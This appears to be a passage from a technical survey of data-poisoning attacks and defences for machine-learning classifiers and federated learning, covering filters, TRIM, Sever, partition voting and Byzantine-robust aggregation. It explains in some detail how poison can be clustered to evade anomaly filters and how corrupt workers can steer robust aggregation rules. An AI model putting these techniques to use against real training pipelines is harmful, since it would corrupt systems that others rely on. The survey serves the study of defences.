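*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) extends the argument by giving suspicious points less weight in the hinge loss. Under similar conditions, the tolerable share of corruption no longer shrinks with the margin or the desired error rate. However, the proven share is 1/2³², about one example in four billion, so the result matters only for how the tolerance scales. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) extends the density condition to more than two classes.

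Kearns and Li's bound can also overstate how much corruption a particular learner tolerates, because it gives the amount that defeats even the best learner. Convex learners can fail with much less. As Talwar recounts, Long and Servedio proved that in the worst case, minimising a convex surrogate loss tolerates only a share of corruption proportional to e · γ. On Enron, a 3% budget added more than 30 points of error, about ten times the budget.

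### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for attacks on a single prediction. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably. They conjecture that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisoned ones. For example, if n is 500 and N is 50,000, the limit is of the order of 100. With 100 poisoned examples, a random sample of 500 would contain one on average.

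Wang and colleagues proved this relationship for several idealised problems, including one in which each class follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. As in Kearns and Li's proof, the attacker makes two data distributions look alike. If the distributions differ by a small amount δ, a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and the attacker can hide the difference by changing about δN of the N training examples. A learner therefore needs many examples to correctly classify an input that is nearly as close to another class's centre as to its own, and an attacker needs to change only a few to get it misclassified.

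If the conjecture is true, better use of clean data also gives better protection. Wang and colleagues tested this on partition voting, the defence Lu and colleagues also tried. They trained on altered copies of each image, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture overestimates the power of untargeted attacks that only add data, because it assumes the attacker can also delete examples and it considers each prediction separately. An untargeted attacker must damage many predictions with the same poison, and the points that change one prediction may not affect another.

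The measured gap between guarantee and attack is large. With 500 parts, the improved voting defence could no longer guarantee any correct predictions on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% poison, but Gradient Canceling lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81% with 3% poison. Stronger attacks may exist, so the true limit could lie anywhere between these results.

The conjecture also leaves out the feasible set. The number n depends only on clean data, so it stays the same when the poisoned MNIST-1-7 images are allowed pixel values up to 10. But the same 3% budget then does more than six times as much damage.

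## How untargeted attacks are detected, and when detection fails

Untargeted attacks lower accuracy, which defenders can measure, and this is the main reason they have a reputation for being easy to detect. Finding the training points that caused the drop is much harder than noticing it. A defender can also use a training method that limits the poison's effect without identifying it.

### Checking accuracy on trusted data

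A defender who keeps a trusted test set, meaning labelled examples that the attacker cannot influence, can test each new model on it before deployment. A larger test set can reveal a smaller fall in accuracy. If a model is right with probability p on each of m independent examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For an accuracy of 97% and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.54 percentage points. Chance would almost never produce a fall of 3 points, which is more than five standard errors, but it could produce a fall of 1 point, which is less than two.

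Suppose the defender raises an alarm when measured accuracy is more than three standard errors below 97%. False alarms then occur in well under 1% of checks. The table shows roughly how often the alarm catches a real drop in accuracy.

| True fall in accuracy | Standard errors, 1,000 examples | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 examples | Chance of an alarm, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.9 | 3% | 47% |
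| 1 point | 1.9 | 15% | 99% |
| 2 points | 3.7 | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 3 points | 5.6 | 96% | nearly 100% |

The strongest attacks on convex learners do far more damage than this. The Enron test set that Koh and colleagues used has 1,035 emails and a normal error rate of 2.9%, much like the example above. Their best attack raised the error rate by about 40 standard errors. MNIST-1-7 is hard to poison, but Suya and colleagues still raised its error rate by 2.4 percentage points with a 3% budget, which is about ten standard errors on its 2,163 test images.

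The check only works if the test labels are trustworthy. Suppose the defender tests on a random part of the incoming data, which contains 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. A clean model that gets 97 of the clean examples right and matches none of the poisoned labels scores 97 out of 103. A poisoned model that gets only 94 of the clean examples right but matches all 3 poisoned labels gets the same score, so the check can't distinguish the two.

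The defender also needs a baseline from before the attack. Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual attack. If accuracy falls by half a point at every retraining, each fall is about one standard error, but after ten retrainings the model has lost 5 points. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier "boiling frog" attacks of this kind on systems that detect unusual network traffic. If the data were poisoned from the start, there is no clean baseline.

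Accuracy can also fall without an attack, for example because spammers change their wording. Running the old and new models on the same recent examples helps distinguish such drift from an attack, because drift affects both models. The comparison can also be more sensitive than the simple check. If the new model gets ten examples wrong that the old one got right, and the reverse never happens, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about once in a thousand times. With 20 changes for the worse and 10 for the better, the net fall is the same but the evidence is much weaker.

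A check after deployment may come too late. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a regression model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% poisoned data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. Even a defender who catches the damage in time may have to go back to an older model, in which case the attacker has still stopped the defender from learning from new data.

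Narrower attacks are largely missed by an overall accuracy check. Changing one prediction in a test set of 1,000 lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the attacker's chosen input is probably not in the test set. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a model could misclassify every member of the group and lose only 1 percentage point of accuracy. A separate test on that group would reveal the damage, but the defender has to know which group to test.

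Backdoors are even harder to notice, because the model stays accurate on inputs without the trigger. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) cite backdoors that work almost 98% of the time after the attacker alters only 0.1% of the dataset. They point out that monitoring a model for drift does not address such attacks, since many leave its performance on validation data unchanged.

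### Why poison tends to look unusual

To find the poisoned points, defenders usually look for anomalies, because a small amount of poison has to outweigh a large amount of clean data. With a 3% budget, there are about 33 clean points for every poisoned one, so the attacker benefits from placing poisoned points far from the clean data, where each one has more influence on the model's weights.

Points that a support vector machine fits by a wide margin have no influence on it, so effective poison must have a substantial loss under the clean model. But the defender doesn't have the clean model, and a model trained on the mixed data may fit the poison well, which is often the attacker's goal.

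Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Each gives every training point an anomaly score and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. Two of them are the sphere and slab filters described earlier, which measure distances from the class centres. The other three work as follows:

| Filter | Anomaly score | How poison can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The point's loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison | Make the model fit the poison |
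| Singular-value | The point's distance from the few directions in which the data mostly vary | Put enough poison in a new direction |
| Nearest-neighbour | The distance to the fifth-nearest training point | Place poisoned points close together |

The mixed Enron dataset contains 4,261 emails, of which 124 are poisoned. Discarding 5% of the dataset removes about 213 emails, so a filter that ranked the poisoned emails reasonably well could remove most of them.

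None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past all five filters. With a 3% budget, an attack that only flips labels raised the error rate on Enron by just 2 points, even when the defender used only the sphere filter. The loss filter kept the error rate under the original minimax attack to 10%.

Koh and colleagues designed new attacks to evade the filters. With the same budget, these attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used.

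### How clusters of poison pass as normal

The new attacks defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by placing the poison in a few tight clusters. A single poisoned point far from the clean data has no close neighbours, but if there are six copies in the same place, each copy's fifth-nearest neighbour is very close. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

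The singular-value filter relies on clean data lying close to a small number of directions. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the data's total squared length, then scores each point by its distance from them. Suppose 100 clean points all lie along one line and their squared lengths add up to 100. One poisoned point of length 2, at right angles to the line, adds 4. This is less than 5% of the new total of 104, so the filter leaves out the new direction and the point gets a high score. Three poisoned points in the same place add 12 out of 112, or 11%. The filter now includes their direction, and their scores drop to zero.

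Clustering also helps the poison pass the loss filter. Fitting one point in a cluster means fitting all of them, which lowers the total training loss more than fitting an isolated point. In the earlier example with 100 clean points on a line, adding 11 poisoned points produces a model with zero loss on the poison and a loss of 1.1 on every clean point, so the loss filter would discard clean points first. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than real data under the trained model.

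Clusters do not defeat the sphere and slab filters, because a 3% budget can hardly move the class centres, so the attacker searches only among points that pass these filters. In the tests with the gradient attack, the sphere filter was essential because it limited how far out the attacker could place points. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error rate on Enron by a few points. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters did not change how well the attack worked.

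Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time, so it is unclear how well they would work together. Combining them might not help much, since the attacks were designed to pass them all. The researchers also considered only automatic filters. A person might notice that a poisoned email's word counts could not come from a grammatical message, but few organisations can inspect all their training data by hand.

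The attackers also assumed they knew how the defender would train the model, and the loss filter worked much better when they were wrong. In one test, the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, and in another it made a single pass over the data instead of training to the minimum. The attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. An attacker who is unsure about the defender's training can choose poison with a lower loss, but then has fewer points to choose from.

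### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

As noted earlier, regularisation generally made the attacked model less accurate when Koh and colleagues used the sphere filter, although it seems a natural defence. A small example shows how a strongly regularised model can fail because it cannot fit both the clean data and the poison. Each point has two features, already multiplied by its label, so a classifier without a constant term is right when their weighted sum is positive. There are 100 clean points at (1, 0.1) and 10 poisoned points at (−12, 9). With very weak regularisation, a support vector machine can use weights close to (0.88, 1.29), which fit both groups with zero loss, so the poison does no harm.

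If the regularisation penalty is so strong that no point reaches the margin, every point keeps contributing to the weights at full strength. The weights are then proportional to the sum of all the points, (−20, 100). The score of each clean point is proportional to −20 + 10 = −10, so the model misclassifies every clean point. With a weaker penalty, the poisoned points would have stopped contributing as soon as the model fitted them.

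Changing the regularisation can instead help a defender who uses the loss filter. It changes the model, so some poisoned points that fitted the model the attacker expected may no longer fit the new one, and the filter can remove them. Koh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise use.

### Testing what each point does

A defender can also test how a training point affects the model instead of how unusual the point looks. "Reject on negative impact", or RONI, trains a model with and without each point and rejects the point if it noticeably worsens performance on a validation set. Nelson and colleagues proposed it for spam filters. RONI can work against a dictionary email because one such message changes the scores of thousands of words.

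RONI is much less useful when many points each do a little damage. On Enron, 124 poisoned emails raise the error rate by about 21 points, or 0.17 points each on average. With 1,000 validation examples, that average effect is about a third of the standard error of the measured error rate. Poisoned points may also do nothing until there are enough of them. In the example with 100 clean points on a line, the first nine poisoned points cause no errors, so testing each one alone would flag none of them.

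Jagielski and colleagues tested RONI on linear regression with a validation set of 50 points. On one model, the error after using RONI was 18% higher than with no defence. RONI also took about 16 seconds on a small dataset of house prices, compared with 0.02 seconds for their own method.

More trusted data would make the search easier. If a nearest-neighbour filter measures distances only to trusted points, poisoned points cannot pass it by clustering together. *SAGE* (2026) takes a similar approach, cleaning training data using their similarity to verified examples. But unusual legitimate points may also be far from every trusted example, and a defender with enough trusted data to avoid this problem could train on those data alone. Koh and colleagues describe it as an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without discarding too much clean data.

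A defender can also use the time at which data arrive to detect an attack, by training small models on data from different periods and looking for one whose predictions differ from the rest. This assumes that the attacker is active only for a short time, which is not true of a gradual attack.

Esfandiari and colleagues take a more general approach, defining effective poisoning and proving that any attack that meets their definition leaves a statistical trace. Their polynomial-time test checks for this trace in data from a source that was once clean. The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has.

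The theorem guarantees only that the test does better than random guessing, although it did much better than that in experiments. Compared with the best earlier method, it missed 0.5 percentage points fewer poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 photographs but 1.2 points more on traffic signs. The definition and the experiments concern backdoors, so they do not show that the test would find the clusters used in untargeted attacks on linear classifiers.

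### Training on the best-fitting points

Since filters can miss poison, some defenders change the training method instead. Koh and colleagues explain why this could work in principle. Suppose training could directly minimise the number of mistakes, and the attacker had a budget of 3%. The best clean model would make at most 3 mistakes on poisoned points for every 100 clean points. Any model that does at least as well on the mixed data could therefore have an error rate on the clean training data at most 3 percentage points higher than the best clean model's. By comparison, the attacks added 21 points of error on Enron's test data.

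The extra damage comes from the surrogate loss, which can be arbitrarily large for a single point. Minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, though. A loss with an upper limit is not convex, so an attacker could try to trap training in a bad local minimum. Practical methods therefore usually keep the convex loss but limit which points can affect the model.

TRIM, developed by Jagielski and colleagues for linear regression, looks for the n points that a single model can fit best, where n is the supposed number of clean points. It works as follows:

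1. Train a model on n points chosen at random from the mixed data.
2. Compute the model's error on every point and keep the n points with the smallest errors.
3. Train again on those points, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

In the earlier regression, 30 poisoned points at x = 3, y = −3 lowered the slope from 1 to 0.57. The new line misses each poisoned point by 4.7 but a clean point at x = 3, y = 3 by only 1.3. If the clean data lie close to the original line, TRIM discards the poison and the slope returns to about 1.

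TRIM also comes with a guarantee. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, and let L be the average loss of the best model on the clean data. The clean dataset is one possible choice of n points, so the best choice has an average loss of at most L. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen points must be clean. Losses are never negative, so the average squared error on those clean points is at most

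L/(1 − α).

With α = 20%, the bound is 1.25 times the loss without an attack. It holds for any data distribution, but it does not cover the clean points that TRIM leaves out. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the remaining points are representative when α is small. But an attacker might be able to influence which points are left out, and the model could fit those badly.

The guarantee also applies only to the best possible choice of points, and TRIM may find a worse one. Suppose the attacker adds a single point at x = 1,000, y = −1,000 to the small regression. The slope becomes −0.998, so the line misses the poisoned point by 2 and a clean point at x = 3, y = 3 by 6. If TRIM starts with the poisoned point in its sample, it discards a clean point and keeps the poisoned one. Jagielski and colleagues limited the range of the features, which prevents this particular attack.

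TRIM worked very well in experiments on predicting warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 20% poisoned data. Without a defence, the strongest attack multiplied the average squared error by as much as 156. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Standard methods from robust statistics did much worse, because the attacks placed poison within the normal range of the data. One of these methods, Huber regression, had more than three times the error of an undefended model.

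These attacks were not designed to evade TRIM, and Koh and colleagues showed how much that can matter. TRIM also requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested estimates from 0% to 10% and found that TRIM's performance depended heavily on choosing the right one. TRIM leaves some poison in the data if the estimate is too low, and removes clean data that the model needs if it is too high.

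### Sever

Sever, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, looks at the gradients of the training points instead of their features or losses. To move the trained model, poisoned points need large gradients that mostly point in the same direction. Sever tries to find that direction:

1. Train a model on all the remaining points, using any ordinary method.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each point and subtract the average gradient.
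3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the total score is too high, remove points above a random threshold and start again.

Sever makes clustering riskier for the attacker because it treats the direction with the most variation as suspicious. A large cluster can pass the singular-value filter, since that filter treats the directions with the most variation as normal.

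Sever's guarantee holds because poisoned points that shift the average gradient also increase the variance of the gradients. Suppose a share ε of the training data is poisoned and has gradients that differ from the average by B in one direction. These points shift the average gradient by about εB and add about εB² to the variance in that direction. If Sever removes points until the variance is close to the clean data's variance, σ², then B can be at most about σ/√ε, and the remaining shift at most about σ√ε. With σ = 1 and 1% poison, B is limited to about 10 and the shift to about 0.1.

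Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound of this form that holds with probability at least 90%. For a convex loss, the model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times σ√ε times the size of the region that the parameters may occupy. Unlike the error of many simpler methods, the bound has no separate factor that grows with the number of features, although the number of examples needed still does. The bound requires that the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction, for any model that training might produce.

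Sever was clearly better than the alternatives on Enron but did not remove all the damage. With 1% poison, the error rate was 7.4%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for other outlier filters and 3% without an attack. On a drug-design regression with 10% poison, the average squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without an attack. The extra computation is modest because each round needs one more training run and one singular vector.

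The tests on Enron included strong attacks by Koh and colleagues, who had not designed them to evade Sever but recommended that someone design attacks that do. Lu and colleagues' later tests with Gradient Canceling were less encouraging, because Sever removed little of the damage when the poisoned images had valid pixel values.

### Partition voting

Another defense limits each training point's influence to a small part of the model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding a poisoned example therefore cannot move any other example, and it can change at most one vote.

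Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, of which 700 classify an image as a 7 and 300 as a 1. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote from 7 to 1, which narrows the gap by two. If the smaller digit wins a tie, the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned examples to change the result, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same with up to 199. The same limit applies to deleting examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one and adding another.

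The guarantee does not depend on the learner, the data distribution or how unusual the poison looks. It only requires training to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors that need poisoned training data to work.

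On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify, the same guarantee held against only nine, or about 0.02% of the training set. If the attacker can only flip labels, each classifier can also learn from the unlabelled images in all the other parts. The guarantee then held against more than 600 flipped labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

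The main drawback is that each classifier trains on very little data. Withstanding 500 poisoned examples requires a gap of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each classifier would get at most 60 on average. That many images is usually enough to recognise a digit, but far too few to classify photographs well.

Like the lethal dose conjecture, these guarantees apply to each prediction separately, so they give a pessimistic bound on the damage from an untargeted attack. If half of the test images are certified against attacks of a given size, no such attack can change those predictions, but a single set of poison may be unable to change all the others.

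*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers. The method splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd classifiers, each on d of the parts, so a classifier still sees about 1/k of the data. A poisoned example affects d classifiers, but some of these may already vote for the class the attacker wants. If a quarter of them do and the rest vote for the right class, the attacker gains only three-quarters as much as the original method's guarantee allows for.

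With the same k, this guarantee is never worse than the original. It raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct prediction by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10, without lowering accuracy on clean data. However, the method requires training and running d times as many classifiers.

There may not be much room for further improvement of this kind. Wang and colleagues show that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner, though that factor could be large in practice.

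### Certifying ordinary training

Other recent work, such as the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues described earlier, tries to give guarantees without replacing the model with a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one framework to certify models against poisoning and to give guarantees about privacy and removing the influence of training data. It assumes an attacker who knows the data, the model's starting point and all the training settings.

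*Abstract Gradient Training* also suggests combining such certificates with voting. With partition voting alone, we have to assume that one poisoned example can always change the vote of the classifier trained on it. If a certificate showed that some of the classifiers could each withstand one or two poisoned examples, the attacker would need more poison to change the result.

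## Attacks that keep training from converging

An attacker who can only add points to a fixed dataset is unlikely to keep a convex learner from converging. With a penalty on large weights, the training loss still has exactly one minimum after poisoning, and standard methods reach it, so the attacks described so far move that minimum.

The main exception is a step size that is too large for the poisoned data. Suppose each step of gradient descent changes the slope w of the small regression by the step size times the average of (y − wx)x. Training converges only if the step size is below 2 divided by the average of x². That average is 1 on the clean data, so a step size of 0.5 works. One poisoned point at x = 100 raises the average to about 11 and lowers the limit to 0.18, so with a step size of 0.5 the slope overshoots further at every step. The victim would notice this immediately and could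 take smaller steps.

Preventing convergence is much easier when data arrive continuously or many machines send updates, because the attacker can act again after each change to the model.

### Learning from a stream

Suppose an online learner changes its slope w by 0.1 · (y − wx)x after every new example. Every clean example is at x = 1, y = 1, and after every 20 clean examples the attacker sends a poisoned one at x = 3, y = −3.

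Training on all these data together would give a slope of 0.38, but the online learner never settles on a value. Each poisoned point lowers the slope to about −0.82, and the next 20 clean examples bring it back to 0.78. Shrinking the step size over time would reduce the swings, but the model would also adapt more slowly to real changes in the data. The bound that Bose and colleagues derived for attackers who respond to each update applies to learners of this kind.

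### One bad worker among many

Large training jobs usually run on many machines. In each round, a central server sends the model to the workers. Each worker computes a gradient on a sample of its data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. In federated learning, the workers are phones or organisations that keep their data and send only updates. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

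A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack. The term comes from earlier research on unreliable computer networks. Theorists usually assume that Byzantine workers can see every message and cooperate with each other.

Suppose nine honest workers each send a gradient of 1. If a tenth worker sends −9, the average is 0 and the model stops moving. If it sends −19, the average is −1 and the model moves in the wrong direction. The median stays at 1 in both cases.

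Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every linear averaging rule has this weakness. Suppose the server multiplies the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ from its n workers by fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ and adds them up. If the last worker wants the result to be U, it sends

(U − Σ λᵢVᵢ) / λₙ,

where the sum runs over the other workers. With ten equally weighted workers and U = 0, this gives the −9 above. Attackers also cancel gradients when they poison a fixed dataset, but there they cancel them only at the target model. A Byzantine worker can do it in every round, wherever the model happens to be.

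The attacker does not need to see the other workers' messages. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a "counter-gradient" attack that estimates the sum of the other workers' gradients from the model's change in the previous round. It needs only the step size, the last two models and the attacker's own last message. When the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small, the honest gradients change slowly enough for this estimate to work. The attacker can then move the shared model to any chosen target, provided the server accepts gradients of any size.

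### Krum and other robust rules

With many parameters, the server can take the median of each one separately, or it can pick one whole vector that seems trustworthy. A simple rule is to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two cooperating attackers can defeat it. Suppose eight honest workers send 1, one Byzantine worker sends −98 and another sends −10. The average of all ten numbers is −10, and the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −10. The first attacker sends a value that won't be picked in order to move the average to the second attacker's value.

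Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores distant vectors. If at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, the server

1. finds the n − f − 2 vectors closest to each vector;
2. adds up the squared distances to them;
3. uses the vector with the smallest sum as its update.

In the example, Krum compares each vector with its six nearest neighbours. The honest vectors score 0 and the vector at −10 scores 6 · 11² = 726, so Krum picks an honest one.

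The guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2 and the honest gradients to be fairly close to one another. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the typical distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the true gradient's length. The chosen vector then points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. Workers can meet this condition by averaging over more examples, since 100 times as many examples cut the noise by a factor of ten. But near the minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so the condition eventually fails.

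Other robust rules combine the updates instead of choosing one. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then applies a form of trimmed mean to them. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the updates in groups and takes the geometric median of those averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. It applies the method to linear regression. Robust rules may also help when one organisation holds all the data. Like Sever, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes removing outlying gradients as a general defence against data poisoning.

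### Hiding within normal variation

Robust aggregation rules have to tolerate some differences between gradients, because honest workers compute them on different data. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits this tolerance by shifting every parameter slightly in each round instead of sending extreme values.

Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 workers. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values are higher than the corrupt workers' values. Two workers are 4% of 50, and 4% of a bell curve lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above its average. The corrupt workers therefore all send the average plus 1.75 standard deviations, which will probably become the median. The attacker can estimate the average and the standard deviation from the corrupt workers' own data.

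Baruch and colleagues tested smaller shifts on neural networks. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, the network lost 66% of its normal accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. It lost the least, 28%, under plain averaging, because the honest workers diluted the shift. But a server can't safely go back to averaging, because the attacker could have one corrupt worker send a huge update while the rest carry out the subtle attack.

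These results are consistent with Krum's guarantee, because the attack works when honest workers' gradients vary more than the guarantee allows. Under the condition above for ten workers, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter is at most a quarter as long as the true gradient, which is too short to reverse its direction.

Baruch and colleagues considered preventing convergence a fairly uninteresting goal because the attacker gains nothing lasting from it. They expected a server that monitors accuracy to notice the attack and start blocking groups of workers. The same small shifts could also plant backdoors.

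### Optimising against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed attacks for particular aggregation rules in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then looks for updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction.

An attacker can push a parameter in the wrong direction under the trimmed mean even though the server discards every malicious value. Suppose eight honest workers propose changing a parameter by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which averages 0.5. Two compromised workers each send −4. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values, which removes both malicious values but also the honest 3 and 4. The remaining values average −0.5, so the parameter decreases instead of increasing.

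To attack Krum, one compromised worker sends a model moved in the wrong direction, and the other compromised workers send near-copies of it so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large movement and halves it until Krum would select the malicious model.

Fang and colleagues tested these attacks on logistic regression, using all ten MNIST digits and 100 workers, 20 of them compromised. The table gives the error rates. The "partial knowledge" attacker sees only the compromised workers' data and models, while the "full knowledge" attacker sees all workers' data and models.

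| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

Krum probably did worst because it uses a single worker's update in each round, while the trimmed mean and the median combine updates from several workers. Those two rules have proven error bounds for strongly convex losses, but the bounds omit constant factors, so a large increase in error does not violate them.

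Training error still fell until training converged, so the attacks produced a bad model instead of preventing convergence. A server that monitored only for sudden rises in training error would not have detected them.

Fang and colleagues also tried the back-gradient data poisoning attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues on a smaller set of 6,000 digits. Generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on a graphics processor. In central training, these examples raised the error rate from 10% to 16%. When they were spread over 20 of 100 workers, the error rate rose by only one or two percentage points under the robust rules. Each compromised worker still computed its gradient correctly from the poisoned data, which limited what it could send.

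The same paper tested a defense against its own attacks, in which the server discarded the updates that most increased the loss on 100 trusted examples. This brought the error rate back to 12% under the attack on the trimmed mean, but lowered it only from 72% to 58% under the attack on Krum.

### How many workers could an attacker control?

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls about a fifth of the workers. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unrealistic for the largest federated systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who corrupt the data on phones, and 0.01% for attackers who break into the software and send arbitrary updates.

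They tested attacks at these limits on systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, where the server picks 25 to 50 clients each round. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
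| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives losses of about 5 percentage points for corrupted data and 2 for arbitrary updates.

Plain averaging holds up mainly because the server rarely picks a compromised client. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised client. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. A single huge update can ruin the model under plain averaging, but this measure does not count the damage if the model was accurate earlier. The results therefore suggest that a server that saves its best model will usually have a good one to return to, but they do not show that training with plain averaging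 is stable.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, kept the accuracy loss from the attacks below one percentage point even when 1% of clients were compromised, and more complicated robust rules did no better. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending arbitrary updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several selected updates) or the trimmed mean. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also enough to stop most data poisoning.

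Whether the assumed shares are realistic depends largely on how easily an attacker can create fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service blocks them, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. Farhadkhani and colleagues are less optimistic about services that learn from user activity, and note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. The limits also do not apply to small groups of organisations. One bank in a group of ten is 10% of the workers, although Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could control a bank's systems for long enough.

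A company without a clean baseline might not notice a loss of a few percentage points, and that loss could benefit a competitor.

### Imitating gradients with data

Corrupting data is easier than taking over a worker's software to send arbitrary gradients, but Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two attacks can produce the same models when the loss is convex. In the system they studied, each user has a personal model, and a penalty pulls these models and a shared global model towards each other. Each user sends the server the gradient of this penalty.

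With the penalty λ‖ρ − θ‖², where ρ is the global model and θ the attacker's personal model, the conversion works as follows:

1. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle at a fixed vector g and the global model settles at a target ρ*.
2. The attacker gets the same result by always reporting the gradient of a fixed personal model, θ = ρ* − g/(2λ), because the penalty's gradient at the target is then exactly g.
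3. The attacker labels enough examples with this personal model that honest training on them reproduces it almost exactly.

The last step requires that a user can always get their preferred model by supplying enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for linear and logistic regression. The theorem also requires a constant step size and covers only attacks whose gradients converge. An attacker who commits to one dataset can therefore steer a convex learner to a chosen model, but can't keep it from converging if the steps are small enough.

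In linear regression, a single poisoned point is enough for the attack, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it. If the poisoned points are of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. On MNIST, 2,000 generated images were enough for an effective attack on a system with 60,000 honestly labelled ones.

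Using the plain distance in the penalty instead of the squared distance stopped the counter-gradient attack in the paper's MNIST test. This change limits the length of every user's gradient to λ, much as norm-bounding does.

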